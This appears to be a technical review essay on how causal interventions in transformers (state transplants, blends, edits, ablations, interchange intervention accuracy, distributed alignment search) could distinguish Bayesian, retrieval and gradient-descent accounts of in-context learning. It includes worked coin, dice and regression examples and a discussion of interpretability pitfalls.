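Even a perfect match in average predictions can leave the posterior undetermined. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with a two-dimensional linear rule and a single demonstration, (1, 1) → 1. It compares a normal prior with one that puts extra probability on weights of zero. Both give a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 for the query (1, −1). But under the normal prior the most likely values are near 0, while under the other prior they are two values on either side of 0. Comparing average predictions, as Raventós and colleagues do, cannot distinguish these cases.

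They address this by letting the network continue the prompt many times and estimating the task from each completed sequence. For a coin, the estimate is the share of heads. The spread of these estimates approximates the network's posterior, and starting from an empty prompt gives its prior. They applied this method to a small transformer trained on eight linear rules. Inference over the training list predicts that the estimates will cluster around those eight rules, while a general learner's estimates should spread out like the normal distribution the rules were drawn from. From an empty prompt, the estimates clustered around the eight rules. For prompts from the training tasks, they matched the posterior of a learner that had memorised the list. For prompts from new tasks, they matched neither that posterior nor the general learner's.

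Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. The network may follow some other rule on new tasks, or its continuations may depend on order in a way that makes the method invalid. The method uses only generated sequences, so even when it works, it cannot show that any activation holds the posterior it recovers.

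## Which intervention results would tell the accounts apart?

An intervention can distinguish two accounts only if they predict different outputs after the same change to the network. An experimenter can derive these predictions by writing each account as a small causal model. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism that computes each variable from the others. An intervention fixes one variable at a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

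All three accounts have the form context → internal variable → prediction, but the variable differs:

- In the Bayesian account, it is a set of posterior weights, one for each possible task. The prediction averages the tasks' predictions under those weights.
- In the learned-optimisation account, it is the current parameter estimate, such as a vector *w* or the bias of a coin. This is really a chain of variables, $w_0 \to w_1 \to w_2$, because each step revises the previous estimate and consults the demonstrations again.
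- In the retrieval account, it is the index of one stored task, which the network then applies to the query.

The last of these is hard retrieval. Soft retrieval that weights the stored tasks by their posterior probability is the same as Bayesian model averaging over those tasks, so no intervention can separate the two.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives a general condition for a simple causal model to describe a more detailed one, such as a network. The condition requires a rule that translates the network's activations into values of the causal model's variables, for example "this activation means a posterior of 0.8 for coin A". Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention in the causal model. Each test below uses an intervention for which at least two of the accounts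 predict different results.

### Why a plain transplant fits every account

The simplest experiment copies a task state, the activation that supposedly holds the internal variable, from a source run into a base run. Suppose the source prompt demonstrates opposites, and the base prompt demonstrates copying and ends with the query "wet". All three accounts predict the output "dry", so that result would not tell them apart. On the Bayesian account, the copied state holds a posterior that favours opposites; on the learned-optimisation account, it holds an estimate fitted to pairs of opposites; and on the retrieval account, it holds the index of the stored task "opposites".

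The three accounts agree about transplants in general. If the network extracts $s(C)$ from the context *C* and a computation *g* applies it to the query $x_\star$, then a transplant from a source context $C'$ changes the prediction from $g(s(C), x_\star)$ to $g(s(C'), x_\star)$, whether *s* is a list of weights, an estimate or an index. A successful transplant is evidence that some state carries the task from the demonstrations to the answer. That counts against mechanisms without such a state, such as an induction head that copies the answer straight from the prompt, but it doesn't favour any of the three accounts.

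Pîslar and colleagues' work on arithmetic shows that a successful swap can reveal little about how a network computes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and compared causal models with different internal variables. Suppose the base is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 4 + 5 + 6. Swapping in the source's value should produce 9 + 3 = 12 if the variable holds the sum of the first two numbers, and 15 if it holds the complete sum. The causal model with the complete sum predicted the result of every swap correctly at every layer, including early layers where the network still represented the three numbers separately. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it is always accurate but doesn't explain how the network adds.

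Simply transplanting a task state is also a weak test of the accounts. (For transplants in large models, see "What does transplanting a task vector into a language model show?") To tell the accounts apart, the experimenter has to intervene on the state in a way that depends on what kind of variable it is.

### Transplant a state, then add evidence

One option is to give the network more evidence after the transplant. For the network trained on coins A and B, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time, the source context could be ten heads and the base context ten tails. If the network can only use the two stored coins, ten heads make the odds on coin A 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so model averaging and hard retrieval both predict heads with probability 0.80 after the transplant. More heads could not raise this, because neither coin has a stronger bias toward heads. A free learner,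 which allows any bias and predicts (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), gives 11/12, or about 0.92.

Now suppose three tails follow. The odds on coin A fall to 4⁷ to 1, which is still 16,384 to 1, so the prediction from the stored coins stays at 0.80. The free learner has now seen ten heads in 13 flips, so its prediction drops to 11/15, or 0.73. This second reading also guards against a misleading success, because if the patch had transferred only a finished answer of 0.92, the tails would not move the prediction to 0.73.

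The number of tails matters. After ten of them, both kinds of network predict exactly 0.50, and the test tells the experimenter nothing.

The patch must also cover the right part of the network. Replacing everything that later tokens can read would simply reproduce the source run, so the experiment would only test outputs again. It is informative only if the experimenter transplants just the component that supposedly holds the task. In a transformer, however, the three new tails can still attend to the base run's ten original flips. A free learner that recounted them would find 13 tails and no heads, and would predict 1/15, or 0.07. That result would show that the network had bypassed the transplanted state, so the experimenter may need to block attention to the original flips.

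Testing how a state responds to further input is an older idea than the current debate. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, took it from theoretical computer science, where one machine simulates another if their states can be mapped so that matching states give the same output and still match after any further input. They applied an approximate version to recurrent networks, which pass their memory from one step to the next, on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. If a network updates its memory as the ideal Bayesian predictor does, maps should work in both directions. A network that produces the same outputs with a different kind of memory should fail the comparison of states.

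The networks' outputs were almost identical to the Bayesian predictor's. The Bayesian predictor also simulated the networks well, but the networks did not always simulate it accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks kept superfluous information, such as the order of coin flips. A Bayesian predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. On the gambling tasks, even untrained networks' states mapped closely onto the Bayesian ones. A close mapping between states is therefore weak evidence until someone changes the state and checks the effect.

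On the coin test, a prediction of 11/12 followed by 11/15 shows that the network isn't confined to the two stored coins, but it doesn't distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian inference with a uniform prior.

### Blend two task states

Hard retrieval differs from the other accounts in allowing nothing between two tasks. An experimenter can therefore mix two task states and watch the prediction as the mixture changes. If the state holds posterior weights, giving coin A a weight λ and coin B the rest should produce

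$$p(\text{heads}) = 0.8\lambda + 0.2(1 - \lambda) = 0.2 + 0.6\lambda$$

which is a straight line. Hard retrieval should stay at 0.20 until coin A becomes the better match, then jump to 0.80.

The straight line appears only if the network stores the weights themselves. It might store the log-odds instead, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model steering in this way. In their formula, the log-odds of a concept are

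$$a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *m* is the steering strength, *N* is the number of demonstrations, *b* is the starting log-odds, and *a*, γ and α are fitted numbers. Steering moves the log-odds along a straight line, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve.

The curve can be steep enough to resemble a jump. Ten heads give log-odds of +13.9 for coin A, and ten tails give −13.9. The predictions for a blend of these two states are:

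| Share of the ten-heads state | Network stores weights | Network stores log-odds | Hard retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An experimenter who tested only shares of 0.25 and 0.75 could mistake model averaging for hard retrieval. Testing many shares near the middle would reveal the intermediate predictions that averaging produces. The experimenter could also blend a state formed after a single head with one formed after a single tail. The log-odds would then range only from −1.39 to +1.39, and the averaged prediction would rise almost in a straight line from 0.32 to 0.68, while the hard-retrieval prediction would still jump from 0.20 to 0.80.

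Averaging over queries can also make an abrupt switch between tasks look gradual. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), a study of language models that perform several tasks at once, blended the task vectors of two tasks in Llama-3 8B and averaged the output probabilities over 100 queries for each mixture. If a model used hard retrieval but switched tasks at a different mixing proportion for each query, the average would show a smooth curve even though each query showed a jump. The shape therefore has to be checked for each query separately.

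Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, built the rival prediction into the test. They set the task component of a small transformer's residual stream to randomly chosen mixtures of three task vectors. They then compared the output with the prediction for the mixture and with the exact prediction of its most heavily weighted task, which is what hard retrieval would produce. The comparison is most useful for even mixtures. With a weight of 0.95 on coin A, for example, averaging gives 0.77 and hard retrieval 0.80, which a noisy experiment may not distinguish. (For tests of this kind, see "Do small transformers form an estimate of the task that can be edited?")

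### The linear-regression trap

A smooth blend can rule out hard retrieval, but it may not separate model averaging from a single parameter estimate. Linear regression, the most popular task in this field, is where the problem is plainest. Suppose task A has weights (2, −1), task B has weights (0, 1), and the query is (3, 1). Task A predicts 5 and task B predicts 1, so averaging the two tasks equally gives 3. Averaging the weights instead gives a single rule, (1, 0), which also predicts 3. This happens for every query and every mixture, because

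$$\lambda\,(w_A \cdot x) + (1-\lambda)(w_B \cdot x) = \big(\lambda w_A + (1-\lambda) w_B\big)\cdot x$$

The network on the left represents two candidate tasks and the one on the right represents a single compromise task, but their average predictions are always the same.

The full predictive distributions of the mixture and the compromise rule do differ. If the answers contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, an even mixture of the two tasks has peaks at 1 and 5 and very little probability near 3. The compromise rule has a single peak at 3, where its probability density is about 3,000 times that of the mixture. An even mixture has two peaks whenever the tasks' predictions are more than two standard deviations apart, so the experimenter should choose queries for which those predictions are far apart.

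A free learner that is unsure of its estimate has a wider distribution, but it still has one peak. Yan and colleagues give its variance for Bayesian regression with a normal prior as

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + x_\star^\top \Sigma\, x_\star\right)$$

where Σ shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Measuring only the spread could therefore mislead, because a poorly informed free learner and a mixture of two tasks can both be uncertain.

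Many regression transformers output one number, so they have no predictive distribution to inspect. A nonlinear task works better for these models. If the answer is the square of $w \cdot x$, and $w \cdot x$ is 5 under task A and 1 under task B, the two tasks predict 25 and 1. The average of those predictions is 13, while the compromise rule predicts 3² = 9.

The same problem arises in tasks that don't resemble regression. The probability that a coin lands heads next is its bias, so an even mixture of coins A and B and a single fair coin both give 0.50. The same is true of the next roll of a die, or the next step of a Markov chain from a known state. Yan and colleagues used dice, Markov chains and linear regression, and scored the regression by the size of the error in the predicted number. Those scores can exclude hard retrieval, but by themselves they can't distinguish averaged tasks from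 averaged parameters.

For coins, the predicted probability of two heads in a row distinguishes the cases. It is ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.34 for the even mixture and 0.25 for a coin known to be fair. For a free learner, it would be 6/12 × 7/13 = 0.27 if blending ten heads with ten tails left the learner with the equivalent of five of each.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) use a related check, which they call a joint dependency intervention, in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. Their sequences contain a cause and two effects, each of which matches the cause with probability *p*. They edit the network's belief about the cause, then read its predictions for both the cause and an effect it has not yet seen. Bayes' rule links these two predictions. If *p* is 0.9 and the edit raises the probability that the cause is positive to 0.8, the probability that the effect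 is positive must be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. An edit that only raised one output would be unlikely to move the other by exactly the right amount.

### Edit an intermediate estimate

Learned optimisation makes a prediction of its own, which is that later layers should partly undo an error introduced at an earlier one. Take a rule with one weight *w*, whose best value for the demonstrations is $w^*$. The curvature *h* says how fast the slope of the loss grows as *w* moves away from $w^*$. A gradient step of size η gives

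$$w' - w^* = (1 - \eta h)(w - w^*)$$

Suppose the experimenter adds δ to the estimate in one run and leaves another run alone. Both runs have the same demonstrations and therefore the same $w^*$, so each step multiplies the gap between them by 1 − η*h*. After *m* more steps the gap is

$$(1 - \eta h)^m\,\delta$$

For example, demonstrations with inputs 1 and 2 have a curvature of 1² + 2² = 5. With a step size of 0.1, η*h* is 0.5, so each step halves the edit. An edit of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1, which is 12.5% of its original size. For a query of 3, the edit should then change the prediction by 0.3. If the network had already finished its calculation and the later layers only read out the result, the edit would not shrink and the prediction would change by 2.4.

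Under the Bayesian and task-retrieval accounts, later layers should simply read the posterior weights or the task index. Neither account implies that these layers would correct an edited value once the network has taken in the evidence. If an experimenter adds 1 to the log-odds of coin A, the log-odds should therefore stay 1 higher.

However, shrinkage alone is weak evidence for an optimiser. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a layer of a language model often adds a vector that points partly against the one the previous layer added. This tendency could shrink an edit on any prompt, with or without demonstrations.

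Gradient descent makes a more specific prediction, because its correction depends on the inputs in the prompt. With several weights, the factor becomes the matrix $(I - \eta H)^m$, where $H = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. If the demonstrations have inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0), the curvature is 5 for the first weight and 0 for the second. With the same step size as before, an edit to the first weight should shrink to 12.5% in three steps, and an edit to the second should remain unchanged, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about that weight. Changing the inputs to (0, 1) and (0, 2) should reverse this pattern, whereas a correction that ignored the demonstrations would stay the same.

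Weakly covered directions fall in between. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) notes that gradient descent needs more steps, and so more layers, as the condition number (the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest) grows. If η*h* is only 0.05 in some direction, 86% of an edit remains after three steps. An experimenter who edited that direction might wrongly conclude that the network had no optimiser.

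The expected figure also depends on the optimiser. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) considers an alternative called Iterative Newton. With one weight, this method keeps an estimate *M* of 1/*h*, improves it by the rule $M' = 2M - hM^2$, and multiplies it by $\sum_i x_i y_i$ to get *w*. Since $1 - hM' = (1 - hM)^2$, each step squares the relative error. If an edit sets *M* to half its correct value, the error goes from 50% to 25%, 6% and 0.4% in three steps. An edit to *w* would vanish at the next step, because the method recalculates *w* from *M*.

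Some networks might not iterate at all. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that outputs the least-squares answer directly, and says the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent is still unclear. With one weight and no constant term, that answer is $\sum_i x_i y_i / \sum_i x_i^2$. Later layers should preserve any edit to this result in full, so adding δ to the numerator should change the result by δ divided by the denominator, however many layers follow.

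A shrinkage other than 12.5% would thus count against gradient descent with that step size, not against every form of learned optimisation. The experimenter also has to estimate the step size from other prompts beforehand. If η can be chosen afterwards, almost any shrinkage will fit. (For experiments on this question, see "Is there causal evidence that transformers run gradient descent on the prompt?")

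### Remove one demonstration's contribution

The accounts also disagree about how demonstrations combine. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) writes Bayes' rule in logarithms. For a task *k* and observations $x_1, \ldots, x_t$,

$$\log P(k \mid x_{1:t}) = \log P(k) + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(x_i \mid k, x_{<i}) - \log P(x_{1:t})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ means everything before $x_i$, and the last term is the same for all tasks. When the observations are independent given the task, each one changes the log-odds between two tasks by an amount that doesn't depend on the other observations. For example, a head adds 1.39 to the log-odds of coin A over coin B, and a tail subtracts 1.39.

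After HHT, the prediction is 0.68. Removing the tail's contribution should raise it to 0.76, and removing one head's should lower it to 0.50. Removing both should leave it at 0.68, because their contributions to the log-odds cancel. The separate changes in probability, +0.08 and −0.18, do not cancel, so the experimenter must test whether the effects add in log-odds. Under hard retrieval, by contrast, removing any single flip after HHHT still leaves coin A as the best match, so the prediction should stay at 0.80.

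In gradient descent, the demonstrations interact after the first step. Let two demonstrations be 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, with a step size of 0.1 and an estimate that starts at zero. A single step gives $w = 0.1\,(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 1.0$, of which the first pair contributes 0.2 and the second 0.8. These contributions simply add, so after one step this test can't tell gradient descent from a network that sums evidence. After two steps, the results are:

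| Demonstrations used | Estimate after one step | Estimate after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 only | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 → 4 only | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The two separate estimates now sum to 1.66 instead of 1.50. Each pair affects the error left for the other to correct. Removing 1 → 2 lowers the estimate by 0.22 when 2 → 4 is present, but by 0.38 when it is not.

This comparison can mislead because, in Bayesian regression, the log-likelihoods add but the resulting estimates of *w* do not. With a standard normal prior and a noise variance of 1, the same demonstrations give estimates of 1.00 and 1.60 separately, and 1.67 together. A non-additive estimate is therefore no evidence against Bayesian inference. The experimenter has to measure a quantity that should add, such as each stored task's log-likelihood.

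A network could also fail strict additivity because it discounts evidence, without taking any gradient steps. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the evidence term grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, more slowly than the number of demonstrations, $N$. If α were 0.5, the first demonstration would add γ to the log-odds and the 101st only about 0.05γ, so the effect of removing one demonstration would depend on how many others there are. To support gradient descent, the interaction between demonstrations should depend on their inputs in the way the update rule requires.

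Removing a demonstration by blocking attention to it also raises the weights on the others, because attention weights sum to one. If a head gives four demonstrations 25% each, blocking one raises the others to 33%. This would create an interaction between demonstrations that has nothing to do with the algorithm. Subtracting one demonstration's contribution while holding the other weights fixed avoids the problem.

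### Delete the stored tasks

A network that only chooses among stored tasks should fail when it can no longer represent which one applies, whereas a general learner should not depend on the list of training tasks. Testing this requires removing the representation of the stored tasks and then running the network on both trained and unseen tasks.

To find that representation, an experimenter can average the network's states over many prompts for each trained task and subtract the overall mean. The resulting task vectors span a few directions, which the experimenter then removes from the residual stream. Because the vectors sum to zero, this is equivalent to giving every stored task the same weight, whatever the context.

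Suppose a network has trained on three dice that land on six with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It now sees 60 rolls of an unfamiliar die, 30 of them sixes, and the third stored die fits the rolls best overall. A network that uses only the stored dice predicts a six with probability 0.30 before the deletion. After the deletion, it predicts 0.20, the average of the three, in every context. A free learner for dice predicts (sixes + 1)/(rolls + 6), which is 31/66, or 0.47.

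The deletion's effect on the free learner depends on how the network is built. If one general learner handles all tasks, the task vectors found by averaging are just three of its estimates, and removing their directions should damage trained and unseen tasks to a similar extent. If the network has a store of tasks and a separate general learner, the deletion should harm trained tasks and leave the 0.47 for the unfamiliar die unchanged. Deleting the general learner's directions should then do the reverse, giving a double dissociation.

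The coin example can't support this test. A coin has only one parameter, so the line joining the two stored coins may also be the line along which a free learner represents every possible bias. If so, deleting it would disable both mechanisms. A six-sided die has five free parameters, and three stored dice span only a plane, which leaves room for a separate representation. Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network whose states stay close to the stored-task directions can't predict accurately for tasks that vary in many more dimensions than those directions span.

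A general learner may also compensate for the loss of the store, making the drop in performance on trained tasks harder to detect. The learner and the store give nearly the same prediction after a long context from a trained task, so the loss of stored knowledge should be easiest to see when the context is short.

Yan and colleagues score the damage as a share of what the network gains from the context. If the context lowers the loss from 1.6 to 1.2, and a deletion raises it to 1.4, the deletion has removed 50% of the gain. As a control, they also delete the same number of randomly chosen directions. (For experiments on language models, see "Do language models recognise tasks and learn new mappings with different parts?")

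### Predictions by account

The table gives predictions for networks that use a single mechanism. Its first column also covers soft retrieval with posterior weights. A Bayesian learner with a prior over all possible tasks should match learned optimisation when the experimenter adds tails or deletes the stored tasks, but model averaging when the experimenter edits the variable or removes a demonstration, so it belongs in neither outer column.

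| Test | Model averaging over stored tasks | Hard retrieval | Learned optimisation by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transplant a state formed on ten heads, then add three tails | 0.80, then 0.80 | 0.80, then 0.80 | 0.92, then 0.73 |
| 2. Blend the states of two regression tasks | Mean changes linearly with the weight; two peaks if the tasks disagree enough | Mean jumps; one peak | Mean changes linearly with the weight; one peak |
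| 3. Edit the variable by δ, with η*h* = 0.5 and three steps to go | The edit persists | The edited index persists | 12.5% of δ remains |
| 4. Remove one demonstration's contribution | Fixed change in log-odds if demonstrations are independent | No change unless another task becomes the best match | Change depends on the other demonstrations, except after a single step from zero |
| 5. Delete the stored-task representation | Context no longer affects predictions for trained or unseen tasks | Context no longer affects predictions for trained or unseen tasks | Similar damage to trained and unseen tasks |

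## When does a successful intervention fail to support an account?

An intervention supports an account of in-context learning only if the edit changed the output through the mechanism that the account describes. The predicted answer can also appear because the edit put the network in an abnormal state, transferred an answer that had already been computed, or activated a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. An edit to the right component can also have little effect if other components compensate.

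### States that no prompt produces

Training adjusts a network's later layers only for the activations that its earlier layers produce from training text. An edit can create an activation outside that set, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network normally works. Suppose an attention head's output along some direction lies between 5 and 7 on every prompt. If replacing that output with zero ruins the answers, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the missing information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats deletion as a change of a certain size and measures how the effect varies with that size.

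Mueller and colleagues point out that patching from a real prompt avoids this problem, because each component takes only values that it reaches on real prompts. But patching part of an activation can create an impossible combination of values. Suppose a coin network stores heads minus tails in one coordinate and the number of flips in another. Ten heads give (10, 10), and one head and one tail give (0, 2). Copying only the first coordinate from the ten-flip run into the two-flip run gives (10, 2), a surplus of ten heads after two flips. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural distribution.

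In the coin example, the experimenter can avoid the impossible state by using a base prompt that also has ten flips. Repeating an edit at several strengths also helps, because an effect that grows within the natural range is better evidence than one that appears only beyond it.

### Patches that carry the answer

In late layers, the state at the final position may already hold the answer, so copying that state transfers the answer rather than the task. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to evaluate a logical formula and tested a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. The hypothesis matched the network almost perfectly at the final output position, although it doesn't describe how the network evaluates the formula.

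Using different queries in the two prompts doesn't fully solve the problem if there are only two possible answers. Suppose the source prompt swaps the labels of film reviews and ends with a good review, so its answer is "negative". The base prompt labels reviews normally. If the base query is a bad review, transferring the task gives "positive" and transferring the answer gives "negative". If the base query is a good review, both give "negative". When good and bad base queries are equally common, a patch that only copies the answer will match the task-transfer prediction half the time.

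The experimenter should therefore score only the pairs for which the two predictions differ. Another control is to copy the state from a position before the source query. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so that state can't contain the answer to a later query.

### Demonstrations that remain readable

As in the coin transplant above, later tokens can still attend to the original demonstrations after a patch at one position. Suppose the base prompt demonstrates copying, the transplanted state comes from English-to-French translation, and the query is "thank you very much". The patched position might produce "merci", but the next word comes from a new position, which attends to the copying examples and may return to English. An experimenter who scored the whole answer might wrongly conclude that the state did not carry the task.

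Later layers at the patched position can also reread the demonstrations. For example, a network might compute the log-odds of two coins in layer 5, compute them again from the same flips in layer 9, and average the results. If an experimenter adds 2 to the first value, the average rises by only 1. One step of gradient descent with η*h* = 0.5 would also halve the edit, but this network contains no optimiser.

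To test whether the network is still using the original demonstrations, the experimenter can block attention to them from the patched position and all later ones. Blocking may itself disrupt the network, so the comparison needs a run with the same block and no transplant. If the network still performs the base task in that run, it has another source of information about that task. If the transplant works only with the block in place, the transplanted state can carry the task, but the network normally also gets task information another way.

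### Compensation that resembles an optimiser

When an experimenter removes one component, others may partly restore the model's answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation.

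In indirect object identification, a much-studied example, a sentence names two people and repeats one of them, and the model must supply the other. It should complete "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, when the heads that copy the name are ablated, a backup head takes over, and other heads that normally suppress the answer do so less. The paper also cites work by Rushing and Nanda that traces some self-repair to layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before each component reads it.

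Rescaling can hide a large loss caused by ablation. Suppose head A writes (2, 3) to the stream and head B writes (1, 1), where the first coordinate favours the right answer. Rescaling their sum, (3, 4), to length one gives an answer signal of 3/5 = 0.60. Ablating A removes two thirds of the first coordinate, but rescaling the remaining (1, 1) raises the answer signal to 0.71.

The experimenter can measure compensation by repeating the ablation with all later components frozen at their values from the intact run. If the logit difference falls by 2 with these components frozen but by only 0.5 when they can change, their changes have made up for 1.5 of the drop. An ablation with little effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the ablated component.

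Compensation could be mistaken for learned optimisation, which also predicts that later layers will reduce an error. For linear regression, though, gradient descent shrinks edits of any size and either sign by the same factor, which depends on the demonstration inputs. A backup head that responds to a missing signal might react to a deletion but not to an addition. Varying the edit's size and sign, as well as the demonstrations, could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

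### What interchange intervention accuracy measures

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), introduced above, is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. For a set *P* of pairs, each with a base prompt *b* and a source prompt *s*, it is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{b\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{b\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $N_{b\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output for the base prompt after the patch, and $A_{b\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

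The score needs a baseline. If the algorithm predicts no change in the answer for 70 of 100 pairs, a patch that does nothing will score 70%, provided the network answers the unpatched prompts correctly. The pairs where the answer should change are more informative.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that IIA uses only the algorithm's answer, not its variables or steps. The coin accounts show that two algorithms can easily get the same score. For a state formed on HHT, model averaging gives heads a probability of 0.68, and hard retrieval gives it 0.80. Both therefore predict "heads" if the score counts only the most likely outcome, and a network following either would score 100%. Distinguishing them requires comparing the probabilities.

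An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. In the logic task of Li and colleagues, the network had to compute "(*p* and *q*) or *r*". The hypothesis that a certain early state held the final answer was wrong, but it had an IIA of about 0.78. It worked mainly when "*p* and *q*" was false, because the answer then equals *r*, and a state that tracks only *r* looks like one that holds the answer.

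Researchers often search for the part of an activation that gives the best score, and this search can inflate the score. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses separate sets of pairs for finding candidate sites, adjusting the intervention and testing it.

### Patches through an unused pathway

Patching part of an activation can succeed through a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number *x*. It has three hidden units with values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

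$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes the number from the input to the output. If an experimenter patches along the direction (1, 1, 0) from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the stored number, but the patch has actually used the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

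Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions that produce the desired output when swapped. In layer 8, DAS found one direction in the MLP and one in the residual stream that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Removing a direction's disconnected part should make little difference if the direction works through the normal mechanism, but should eliminate most of the effect if it relies on a dormant pathway.

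The MLP direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% without its disconnected part. Patching the entire MLP moved the logit difference 8% the other way, which is another sign that the direction didn't reflect the MLP's normal role. The residual-stream direction held up much better, with reductions of 140.7% before and 127.5% after the removal. (A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the preference has reversed.)

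Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the test and the evidence. In the copying network, they apply the test to the third unit, which does carry the number. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject a sound explanation.

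That calculation uses the shortened direction without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, so they rescale it to length one, and the output is then 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes this version of the test, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same line. The copying network therefore illustrates the problem but can't validate the test.

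Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that one component can matter without changing the answer alone, since three such components together would change it. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, which fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the source's answer.

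The two groups also disagree about whether a newly activated pathway is an illusion or a discovery about the network. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output. But the three accounts of in-context learning describe what a network does with ordinary prompts, so evidence for them has to come from the pathway the network uses for those prompts.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but unusual internal states could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful patches depended on them and were therefore misleading. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the misleading patches were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones in every model, so greater distance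 was not a sign that a patch was misleading.

A better test restricted later neurons to the values they take in normal runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. It worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. DAS tended to find the planted pathways. In the pronoun task, when the pathways were of the easily detected kind, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them.

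It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons with activations outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one subject–verb agreement search that deliberately avoided the directions known to matter. The test could have missed pathways whose neurons all stay within their normal range.

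### Can a flexible map match any algorithm?

DAS rotates an activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them and rotates the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible function can replace the rotation. They proved that such a map can then match any algorithm to any network with perfect IIA, under five assumptions:

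- The possible inputs are countable, as text prompts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

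Under the first two assumptions, each activation uniquely identifies its prompt. In principle, a flexible enough map can identify the prompt from the activation, compute the value that any chosen algorithm would, and ensure that a swap produces an activation with the required output. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

The last assumption limits how far the result applies to in-context learning. Retrieval and learned optimisation give different answers for many unseen tasks, so one network can't satisfy the assumption for both accounts on those prompts. On long prompts from trained tasks, the two accounts often agree, so a nonlinear map could match the network to either.

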